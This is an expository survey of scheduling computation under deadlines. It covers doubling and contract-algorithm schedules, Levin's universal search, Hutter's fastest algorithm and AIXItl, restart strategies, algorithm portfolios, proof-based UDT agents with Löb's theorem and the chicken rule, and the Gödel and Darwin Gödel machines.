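The right-hand side is smallest at *b* = 2, where it equals 4. It rises to 4.5 at *b* = 1.5, because the agent spends too much time on short runs, and at *b* = 3, because the agent waits too long for the next result. According to Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, Zilberstein et al. showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no other sequence of runs on one processor, however irregular, gives a value below 4.

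With *m* processors, the best possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

as Bernstein and colleagues prove. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten. The agent assigns runs to the processors in rotation and makes each run (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the one before. For two processors that factor is √3, so one processor does runs of 1, 3 and 9 seconds while the other does runs of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6.

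The single-processor problem is nearly identical to an old puzzle about a robot that has to find a goal on a line without knowing which direction it is in. The robot goes a short way in one direction, returns, goes twice as far in the other, and keeps alternating and doubling until it finds the goal. In the worst case it travels nine times the distance to the goal, and no strategy guarantees less.

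The factor of 4 applies to time, and its effect on the quality of the answer depends on the algorithm. If quality improves slowly, an answer from a run a quarter as long may be almost as good. If the algorithm needs 7 seconds to produce anything, the agent has no answer until the 8-second run ends at 15 seconds.

### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian extend the doubling schedule from runs of one algorithm to whole programs. The designer finds a good program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and a universal program runs them one after another.

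Their three procedures have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. None finishes within 1 second, the 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second one is best for 8 seconds. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best program for a deadline equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, reaching quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. Neither program has a result before half a second, and the universal program is ahead from then on, so it does at least as well for any deadline.

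On the same machine, the universal program is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the program designed for that deadline, because the 7-second procedure ends at 11 seconds, which is too late. Leaving out the pointless repeat of the 2-second procedure would by itself raise the universal program's value to 0.21.

The general theorem uses a weaker standard than bounded optimality. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant *k*, running it on a machine *k* times faster gives worst-case results at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Suppose part *j* of the universal program meets this standard for its own deadline with a constant *k_j*. Then on a machine faster by a factor of

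$$k \geq 4\max_j k_j$$

the universal program has, at every moment, an answer at least as good in the worst case as the program designed for the actual deadline. If the parts need a machine up to three times faster, the universal program needs one twelve times faster. The theorem requires the constants to have a maximum, which isn't automatic when the list of parts is infinite.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a warning comes just before the deadline, the program can stop then. If the value of acting instead falls with each second of delay, Russell and Subramanian have the designer supply an aspiration level, which is a quality good enough to act on. In the example, each procedure gains 0.1 in quality per second. If delay subtracts 0.05 per second, the agent should keep computing until quality reaches 0.7, and if it subtracts 0.15 per second, the agent should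 act immediately. The answers look the same in both cases, so the program can't infer the right stopping point from them.

In the theorem, the aspiration level is the quality that the best program for the actual cost would reach, and a designer who knows that quality already knows a good deal about the best program. The universal program is most useful when the deadline comes with a warning, as in the simulated mail sorter, where the next letter's arrival is announced. There, on a machine four times faster, it sorted more letters and read them more accurately than the best program for each pattern of arrivals did on the slower machine, but most designers with the faster machine would run their best program on it too.

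### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin applied dovetailing to all programs at once. His search works on problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, such as factoring a number. It runs every program, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. A program *p* of *l(p)* bits gets a share 2^(−*l(p)*) of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which the designer can arrange by choosing a suitable programming language.

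If *p* takes *time*⁺(*p*) to produce an answer and have it checked, then Levin's search finishes within

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot time^{+}(p)$$

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including ones nobody has thought of. The factor depends on the program's length but not on the problem's size. So if some program factors *n*-digit numbers in time proportional to *n*³, Levin's search does too.

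An ordinary computer can carry out the search in phases. In phase *i*, it runs each program *p* of fewer than *i* bits for 2^(*i*−*l(p)*) steps, starting from the beginning every phase. A phase takes at most 2^*i* steps. As in the doubling schedule, the repeated runs multiply the total time by at most about 4.

The main obstacle is the factor 2^(*l(p)*), which is about a million for a 20-bit program. If a 100-bit program would find the answer in a microsecond, the bound for Levin's search is about 10^24 seconds, or 40 quadrillion years. A program of that length is only about twelve characters of text. For a program of one kilobyte, the factor has more than 2,400 digits. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) stresses that the theory of optimal search ignores constant factors completely, and suggests that people must have efficient and fairly universal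 methods of guessing built in.

Because the theory ignores constant factors, it can't be used to tell good schedules from bad ones. Hutter points out that Li and Vitányi's simple scheme, which gives each program in a list half the steps left over by those before it, is as good as the phased search up to a constant factor. This is because the phased search is itself a program in that list, so it gets a fixed share of the steps. If it is program 200, that share is less than one step in 10^60.

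Designers can reduce the slowdown by giving larger shares of computing time to the programs they expect to work. *The New AI* explains that the shares can follow any probability distribution *P* over programs, and the slowdown for a program *p* is then 1/*P(p)*. A designer who gives the right program a probability of one in a thousand waits a thousand times as long as that program needs. Hutter notes that Levin search, "when handled with care", has been applied successfully despite its enormous slowdown.

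Levin's search never stops if the problem has no solution. It also needs a quick way to check a proposed solution, which few decisions have. Checking a proposed factor of a number takes one division, but checking that an action is the best one available may be as hard as finding it.

### Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm

Hutter removes the large factor by running only programs that provably do the job. His algorithm starts from a program *p\** that solves the problem, possibly very slowly, and divides the machine among three processes that run side by side:

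1. With 10% of the time, the algorithm lists all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program *p* always gives the same output as *p\** and takes at most *t_p(x)* steps on any input *x*, the algorithm adds *p* and *t_p* to a list.
2. With another 10%, it calculates *t_p(x)* for the input it actually has. Each pair on the list gets a share of this time that halves with every bit in *p* and *t_p*. The algorithm keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
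3. With the remaining 80%, it runs that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the best program found by then. The algorithm stops when one of these runs finishes.

For every program *p* with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where *time_{t_p}(x)* is the time it takes to calculate the bound *t_p(x)*. The 5 comes from the doubling in the third process. A run long enough for *p* to finish needs at most 2*t_p(x)* steps, and all the runs up to and including it take at most twice that, or 4*t_p(x)*. Dividing by 80% gives 5*t_p(x)*. A larger share for the third process brings the factor down towards 4, which is as low as Hutter could get it. (*The New AI* puts it at just over 1.)

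Hutter's example is the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about 2*n*³ steps by the school method. Suppose an undiscovered method takes *n*² log *n* steps, and has a proof that it works and a bound on its running time that is quick to calculate. For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would take only about five times as long as that method. Levin's search can't do this, because it would have to check each proposed product, and Hutter knew of no way to do that in fewer than about *n*^2.81 steps.

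Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program has a much faster alternative, and no computable method lists these ever faster programs. Hutter's result is consistent with this because his algorithm uses only provably correct programs.

The two constants are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(proof)+1} \cdot O\!\left(l(proof)^2\right)$$

where *l(proof)* is the length of the proof in bits. The algorithm has to go through every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. Leaving out the unknown constant in the *O* term, a proof of just 100 bits gives a *c_p* of about 10^36 steps. A computer that does 10^18 steps a second would need about 32 billion years for that.

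A realistic proof is far longer. For a proof of 10,000 bits, which is little more than a page of text at most, *c_p* is about 10^3,020. The school method takes fewer steps than that for any matrix with up to about 10^1,006 rows, so the guarantee offers no improvement at those sizes. The other constant, *d_p*, is also enormous, at about 5 × 10^332 for a 1,000-bit program with a 100-bit formula for its time bound.

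On any input of practical size, Hutter's algorithm would run the program it started with, because it would not yet have found a better one. It would take up to about five times as long as that program alone. This slowdown is tolerable but brings no benefit.

The guarantee is also weaker for programs whose running time is hard to predict. The only way to calculate the bound may be to run the program and count its steps. In that case *time_{t_p}(x)* is about as large as the running time, and the algorithm is slower by a factor of *d_p* + 5, much as in Levin's search. An agent's proof search is such a program, because no computable formula gives its running time.

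### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl applies a similar idea to an agent that acts repeatedly in an unknown environment. It is a computable substitute for AIXI, his ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXItl considers only programs of at most *l* bits and lets each run for at most *t* steps per decision.

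Every candidate program returns an action and an estimate of the expected reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule alone would always favor a program that recommends a terrible action and estimates an enormous reward, so AIXItl admits a program only after finding a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. It searches for these proofs once, before its first decision, and considers only proofs up to a length the designer sets. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine similarly requires a proof before it changes its own code.

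By AIXI's measure of expected reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits *t* and *l* that has such a proof. Hutter describes it as superior to "any other" agent within those limits, but this omits the proof requirement. The result doesn't cover good programs that have no such proof or whose proof is too long.

Each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps, since AIXItl has to run all the admitted programs. If each program gets a microsecond, a decision takes about 18 minutes with *l* = 30, which limits programs to less than four characters, and 40 quadrillion years with *l* = 100. The search for proofs beforehand also takes time that doubles with each extra bit of proof length. AIXItl shows that the best agent within fixed limits is computable in principle, at least among agents with proofs, but its own computation exceeds the time limit *t* by a factor on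 the order of 2^*l*.

### Restarting a search

Some procedures make random choices, so a second attempt may succeed quickly where the first got stuck. The proof search described earlier succeeds within a second 999,999 times in a million and otherwise runs forever, so its average running time is infinite. If each attempt is an independent random draw, restarting the search every second until it succeeds reduces that average to about one second at most.

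Let *T* be the running time of a single attempt and *F(c)* the probability that it finishes within *c* seconds. An agent that restarts every *c* seconds needs 1/*F(c)* attempts on average, so its expected total time is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)]}{F(c)}$$

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the agent knows the runtime distribution, no strategy beats restarting at the best fixed cutoff. For an unknown distribution, they proposed runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After every two runs of a given length, the schedule adds one twice as long. The first fifteen runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time. The schedule in effect dovetails between cutoffs. If the best strategy has an expected runtime of *O*, this schedule has one of at most about *O* log *O*, because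 it splits its time among roughly log *O* different lengths.

Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, measured how much restarts help. They modified two of the fastest solvers of the time to break ties between equally promising choices at random and to restart after a set number of backtracks (retreats from a dead end). A logistics planning problem that had taken 108 minutes now took 95 seconds on average. Solving time fell from more than 24 hours to 165 seconds for a circuit design problem, and from more than 24 hours to 1.4 hours for scheduling a league of 16 teams.

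How well restarts work depends on how often a search gets stuck. In scheduling a 12-team league, the chance that a run lasts longer than *x* backtracks fell roughly as *x*^(−0.7) for long runs. Doubling *x* multiplies that chance by only 0.62, so a long run that has reached *x* backtracks is more likely than not to reach 2*x*. If the chance falls no faster than 1/*x*, the average run length is infinite. Gomes and colleagues found no such pattern on a problem about stacking blocks, where restarts cut the average time only from 30 to 23 minutes.

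The choice of cutoff matters a great deal, as their results for the logistics problem show:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | more than 300,000 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail, yet the total computation is far lower than with a cutoff at which a third of runs succeed. Gomes and colleagues found good cutoffs by trial and error, and the improved times don't include that effort. They also compared the average of many random runs with a single run of the original solver, and that run may have been unlucky.

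Luby's schedule needs no trial and error, but it can be slower than never restarting. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that always takes the same time, so every shorter run is wasted. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) makes the same criticism. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) tested restarts on a randomised SAT solver. A fixed cutoff was on average 2.7 times faster than Luby's schedule but only 1.06 times faster than no restarts at all. On the 33 problems with the longest running times, it was 1.2 times faster than no restarts.

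*Black-box Acceleration* also describes a newer strategy whose expected time is at most a constant times

$$e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln T]}$$

This is the geometric mean of the running time, which is never larger than the ordinary average. Apart from the constant, the strategy is therefore never slower on average than the original algorithm. But if the algorithm has any chance of running forever, the geometric mean is infinite too, so this bound no longer limits the running time, while Luby's bound still holds.

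A 2025 paper, *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, replaces Luby's sequence with a random rule. Before each run, the agent draws a whole number *t* with probability *c*/*t*², where *c* is about 0.61, and runs the algorithm for *t* seconds. It draws 1 second 61% of the time, 2 seconds 15% of the time and 4 seconds 4% of the time. Each range over which the run length doubles, such as 4 to 8 seconds, gets about the same expected time, as in Luby's schedule, but the agent doesn't need to track its place in a sequence.

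When a run may go on forever, the random rule can take infinite time on average, because the numbers it draws have an infinite average (the terms *c*/*t* add up without limit). For example, if each attempt has a 50% chance of finishing within a second and otherwise never finishes, the rule usually succeeds within a few seconds, but its average total time is infinite. Luby's sequence avoids this because its early runs are always short. An agent could get the same protection by capping the length of its early runs.

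Later in 2025, *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* applied restarts to programs that plan a robot's path by random exploration. Wedge and Branicky had shown in 2008 that a well-chosen cutoff speeds up such programs, but they had no strategy for problems with an unknown runtime distribution.

### Portfolios of algorithms

An agent can also run several algorithms, or several copies of one algorithm, side by side. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, compared this to spreading money over several investments. If two algorithms would take *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds alone and get shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the machine, the portfolio finishes after

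$$\min\left(\frac{t_1}{f_1},\ \frac{t_2}{f_2}\right)$$

seconds. The designer looks at both the average of this time and its standard deviation, which Huberman and colleagues call the risk.

Unequal shares can work much better than equal ones. Suppose a randomised program takes either 1 second or 100 seconds, with equal probability. One copy takes 50.5 seconds on average. Two copies at half speed take 51.5, because when both are slow the agent waits 200 seconds. But if one copy gets 90% of the machine and the other 10%, the average drops to about 31 seconds. The small share adds only about 0.1 seconds when the main copy is quick, and when the main copy is slow, the other has an even chance of finishing after 10 seconds. The standard deviation also falls, from 49.5 to about 46 seconds. Restarting the program every second would cut the average to 2 seconds, but the agent would have to know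 the right cutoff.

*Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, Huberman and Lukose's patent on the method, reports a similar result for colouring a graph. The task is to colour 100 points with three colours so that no two connected points match. They ran a randomised search 10,000 times on one graph and used the measured times to find the best way to split computing time between two copies of the search. The best splits gave one copy between 1.3% and 6% of the time. With a share of 1.3%, the portfolio was on average 22% faster on 20 other graphs, and its risk was 10% lower. The gain is modest compared with the best results from restarts, but it didn't require measuring running times on each new graph.

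Mixing different algorithms is useful only if no single one is best throughout the run. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013, a reissue of a 1997 paper), Gomes and Selman compared four search methods on grids in which each symbol must appear once in every row and column. In many cases, one method had solved at least as many problems as any other at every point in the run, so mixing methods offered no benefit. On an empty 20 × 20 grid, however, one method was more likely to succeed within the first few backtracks, and another did better after that.

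Gomes and Selman calculated the best portfolio for this case from 10,000 runs of each method. With two processors, both should use the method that is better in the long run. With five, switching two of them to the method that more often finishes early lowers the average time and slightly raises the risk. With twenty, all should use that second method, because at least one of the twenty copies is likely to finish early. So even when neither method is always better, the best portfolio may be copies of just one. Gomes and Selman returned to the subject in *Algorithm portfolios* (2001).

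Portfolios work best when the algorithms have trouble with different problems. Huberman and Lukose show that both the average time and the risk fall as the correlation between two algorithms' running times becomes more negative. An agent that needs to know whether a statement is true can pair a search for a proof with a search for a disproof, since in a consistent formal system at most one of them can succeed. Splitting time equally between them at most doubles the wait for whichever succeeds, compared with running that search alone. If the system can neither prove nor refute the statement, both searches run forever, however the time is divided.

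## Procedures that act only on what they can prove

In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its own actions and takes the action with the best proved result. His forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, was an early attempt to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise. Under UDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its program everywhere that program runs.

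### How the agent chooses

The agent and the world are both programs, with no randomness in either. The world program runs the agent and computes a payoff from the action it returns. The agent has the source code of both programs and proceeds as follows:

1. List all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
2. Note every proved statement of the form "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*".
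3. Take the action with the highest payoff among those statements.

In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a post from 2012, Slepnev uses a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 otherwise. Let *A* be the action the agent takes and *U* the payoff. The world's code gives short proofs of

$$A = 1 \Rightarrow U = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A = 2 \Rightarrow U = 10$$

and neither proof requires working out what the agent will do. The agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

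Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* explains how an agent can go wrong if it uses the simpler procedure of plugging each action into the world program and comparing the payoffs. The world may contain another program, such as a predictor's model of the agent, that has different code but always returns the same action as the agent. Plugging in an action changes the agent's output but not the prediction. An agent that can prove the two programs equivalent takes both into account.

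Relying on proofs creates another problem. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Since the agent takes action 2, the statement "if I take action 1, the payoff is 100" is true. If the agent proved this statement before acting, it would prefer action 1.

Slepnev's agent can't find such a proof, as long as its formal system is consistent and the length limit leaves a little room. If it did, that proof and the proof that action 1 yields 5 would together show that the agent doesn't take action 1. A few more steps would then prove "if I take action 1, the payoff is a billion", because the premise is provably false. The agent would therefore take action 1. The system could prove that too, by going through the agent's calculation step by step, and it would contradict itself.

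The system can also go through the agent's actual calculation, which ends in action 2, and so prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But that proof has to record the whole search, so it is too long for the search to find.

### When the limit is too short

Suppose the world runs a billion-step calculation before giving a reward of 10 for action 2, and the only way to prove that the calculation ends is to write out every step. An agent that searches proofs of up to a million symbols will prove that action 1 gives a reward of 5 but nothing useful about action 2, so it takes action 1. If it can prove nothing about either action, it takes its fallback action, as it would have done without searching.

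A longer limit would fix this example, but another example could require an even longer one. In his 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objects that the limit is a "magic constant" that the designer can't derive from the world program. Raising it also takes much more computation, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with their length. When a commenter remarked that the agent could not finish even a toy problem this way, Slepnev agreed that the design was "completely impractical" and said he had meant it to clarify what "could" means for a deterministic program.

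*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a variant that looks for lower bounds, such as "if I take action 2, the payoff is at least 7", and takes the action with the highest bound. If the system proves only true statements, the agent gets at least that much, because taking the action makes the premise true. This guarantee holds whenever the search stops, so the procedure is close to an anytime algorithm. The guarantee doesn't cover the payoffs the agent gave up. With the billion-step calculation, the agent correctly proves that it will get at least 5, and loses the other 5.

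### The choice between 5 and 10

Slepnev's first agent reads every proof up to its limit and keeps the highest payoff for each action. An agent that stops at the first proof it finds for each action can be misled by spurious proofs. These are valid proofs of "if I do this, I get that" statements that are true only because the agent doesn't take the action.

The standard example depends on Löb's theorem. Write □*P* for "the system *S* proves *P*". The theorem says that

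$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } (\Box P \Rightarrow P), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } P$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □*P* ⇒ *P* only if it also proves *P*. This may be surprising, since the implication only expresses trust in the system's own proofs, and one might expect a good system to prove it for every *P*.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *S* proved □*P* ⇒ *P* but did not prove *P*. Then adding "not *P*" to *S* as an axiom would give a consistent system. This larger system would prove that *S* does not prove *P*, and so prove its own consistency. No consistent system of this kind can do that.

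Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies the theorem to an agent that can take 5 or 10. To match Slepnev's world, let action 1 pay 5 and action 2 pay 10. Suppose the agent tries out possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. For action 1 it tries 5 first, and for action 2 it tries 0 first. The agent's source code reveals this order, so the system can reason about it:

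1. Suppose the system proves that the agent takes action 1.
2. Then it also proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, and therefore that "if I take action 2, the payoff is 0".
3. The agent tries 0 first for action 2, so it records 0. For action 1 it records 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes action 1.

The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if it is provable that I take action 1, then I take action 1". By Löb's theorem, it then proves that the agent takes action 1. The agent therefore takes 5 and leaves 10, although every statement it relied on is true. The only flaw in the proof search is the order in which it tries the payoffs.

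The argument requires knowledge of the search order. Benson-Tilsen points out that without it, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes action 2, which is a contradiction.

An agent that accepts proofs from elsewhere is also at risk from spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that follows any valid proof that an action is best. A separate program looks only for a proof of the statement "action 1 pays 5, and anything else pays at most 5". If that statement is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the statement is true because the agent never does anything else. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake and takes action 1, receiving 5.

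This can happen without anyone intending it. In the world with the billion-step calculation, the genuine proof that action 2 has a payoff of 10 is very long, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 is short because it can skip the calculation. A designer who makes the agent start with the actions that probably have the shortest proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, may get the spurious one. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation led to a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof, and a test of its behaviour would not reveal the fault.

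### Playing chicken

Nesov proposed a remedy: if the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. The name for this rule, "playing chicken with the universe", comes from the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev's 2011 agent uses it as follows:

1. If the system proves that the agent doesn't take action *a*, take *a*.
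2. Otherwise, find a payoff *u* for every action *a* such that the system proves *A* = *a* ⇒ *U* = *u*. If some action has no such proof, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proved that action 2 pays 0. It also proves that action 2 pays 10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 2. By the first step, the agent would then take action 2, and the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it can't prove that action 2 pays 0. The agent therefore finds only the payoffs 5 and 10, and it takes action 2, which pays 10.

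For the same reason, the agent never has to carry out its threat to take any action that the system proves it won't take. If the system proved this about an action, the agent would take it and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. Slepnev originally wrote that carrying out the threat would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. If the agent is an ordinary program, the system only needs to be consistent. The system can prove the result of any finite calculation, so if the agent carried out the threat, the system would prove both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't.

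To get past the first step, the 2011 agent must establish that no proof of a certain kind exists, of any length. If there is none, an ordinary program would search for it forever. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program stops. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for the proof would stop. Turing's theorem rules out building the device, so the agent defines the right choice without providing a method for finding it. However, the agent needs no arbitrary limit on its search, and it always takes the action that the formal system proves best, if there is one.

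If an agent records the first payoff it can prove for each action, its designer can get the effect of the chicken rule by making it try an impossibly high payoff first for every action. An agent that proved it won't take an action would then also prove the impossible payoff for that action, and would act on something false. Trying the highest possible payoff first also works. Benson-Tilsen proves that with any other order, there are worlds in which the agent fails to take its best action, however high that action's payoff is.

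Slepnev's 2012 post describes an agent that needs neither the oracle nor the fixed limit. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action. It then searches for a proof that it won't take some action, checking proofs up to length 10^*L*, where *L* is the length of the longest proof from the first search. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest proved payoff. If one of the payoff proofs were spurious, the second search would be long enough to find the honest proof of that action's payoff too, and the two together would prove that the agent won't take the action. Under the chicken rule, the agent would then take an action it had proved it wouldn't take. This can't happen in a sound system, so the agent can't have started from a spurious proof.

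This fails if honest proofs are exponentially longer than spurious ones. It is also extremely slow. Even if *L* were only 30 and the limit counted steps, the second search would take 10^30 steps, or about 32,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. Slepnev agreed with a commenter that searching up to *L* + 1 should be enough in practice, but said the larger bound made the agent easier to reason about. The agent may also never finish the first search. This happens if the calculation before the payoff for action 2 runs forever and the system can't prove anything about its result. The original agent, with its fixed limit, would have taken the 5 in that case.

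Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the chicken rule even where it works, because the rule protects the agent by making it unable to predict its own behaviour. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its code would keep the rule, or how to extend the rule to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

### The proof-based approach and the graphical one

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with an approach based on diagrams. A counterpossible is a statement about what would happen if something logically impossible were true, such as a deterministic program returning a different action from the one it returns.

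In the graphical approach, the designer draws a network in which arrows show what depends on what. One node stands for the output of the agent's program, and arrows lead from it to every place where that program runs. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node to that action and follows the arrows.

Soares and Fallenstein find two obstacles. First, nobody has a general method for drawing the network. Such a method would have to recognise the agent's program even in another programming language, and represent looser connections, such as an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Second, it isn't clear how changing one program's output should affect related programs that never refer to it.

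Proof search avoids drawing the network, because a proof about the world's code already accounts for these connections. Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof, it takes the first action in alphabetical order. Because it starts with the best outcome, it has the protection that Benson-Tilsen describes.

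That protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". The system proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it reports "Med" as the best action the program could take. A designer therefore can't use the procedure to find out how another program should have acted.

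They conclude that neither approach is satisfactory. The proof-based one needs a halting oracle, fails when no proof exists, and does not clearly extend to worlds that involve chance. They also doubt that logical "if" statements correctly express what would happen if the agent acted differently, and they leave open whether any general method exists. They wanted to define a good decision because, without a definition, it is hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut.

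### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applies the proof requirement to an agent's changes to its own code. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that includes the cost of computing. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

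$$u[s(t) \oplus (\text{switch} = 1),\, Env(t)] > u[s(t) \oplus (\text{switch} = 0),\, Env(t)]$$

where *s(t)* is the machine's state at time *t* and *Env(t)* the state of the environment. The left side is the expected utility of running the new program, and the right side that of keeping the present code. Once the searcher has the proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

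Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the proof must show that adopting the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite with such a proof "globally optimal", even though a much better program may exist that the searcher would never find or could never prove to be better.

The ⊕ sign means the formula replaces the value of the switch and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. This amounts to plugging in an action, so the machine doesn't depend on "if" statements with false premises the way Slepnev's agent does. But the machine seems to have the weakness Nesov describes, because the formula holds the environment fixed even if the environment contains a predictor that has already reacted to the machine's choice.

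Incompleteness limits the machine however fast its hardware is. It must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove from its axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it never proves any rewrite useful. He replies that people can't do much in such cases either. But people often adopt changes they can't prove useful, and many of those changes work.

A rewrite of the proof searcher is especially hard to justify because the new searcher will approve further rewrites, and Schmidhuber points out that the original proof has to cover all of them. Ideally, the machine would prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents this, except for statements the system already proves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) refers to research on how an agent can overcome this "Löbian obstacle" and trust its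 successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious to change.

The search is a version of Levin's universal search, run over programs that write proofs, and it has the same enormous slowdown. Even at 10^18 steps a second, it could take some 40 billion years to reach the first step of a proof-writing program with 20 instructions, each chosen from 64 possible ones.

Some useful proofs could be short, because the machine only has to show which of two expected utilities is higher, without calculating either. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to replace it, whatever the exact gain. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts out running AIXItl, which takes an enormous time to prepare, in an environment where pressing a lever brings reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever.

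### Replacing the proof with a test

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof requirement because, for most changes, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. Its example is a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model responds to it, which no axioms describe, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another.

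The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, consisting of Python code around a language model that stays fixed. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study records of its own failures, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
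4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was tested on, compared with 20.0% for the original. Zhang and colleagues also ran the process on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, and tried the resulting agents in conditions for which the process had not selected them:

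| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains carry over to other models and tasks, though some are much smaller there. The archive also matters, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. A version that always modified its latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

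A test gives no guarantee about any particular change. Zhang and colleagues judged most SWE-bench agents on at most 60 tasks. An agent that solves half of all such tasks will typically score 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low on 60, so the test can't distinguish a change that helps by 2 points from one that does harm. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates progress. The winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which hadn't been selected for its score, got about 14% on both.

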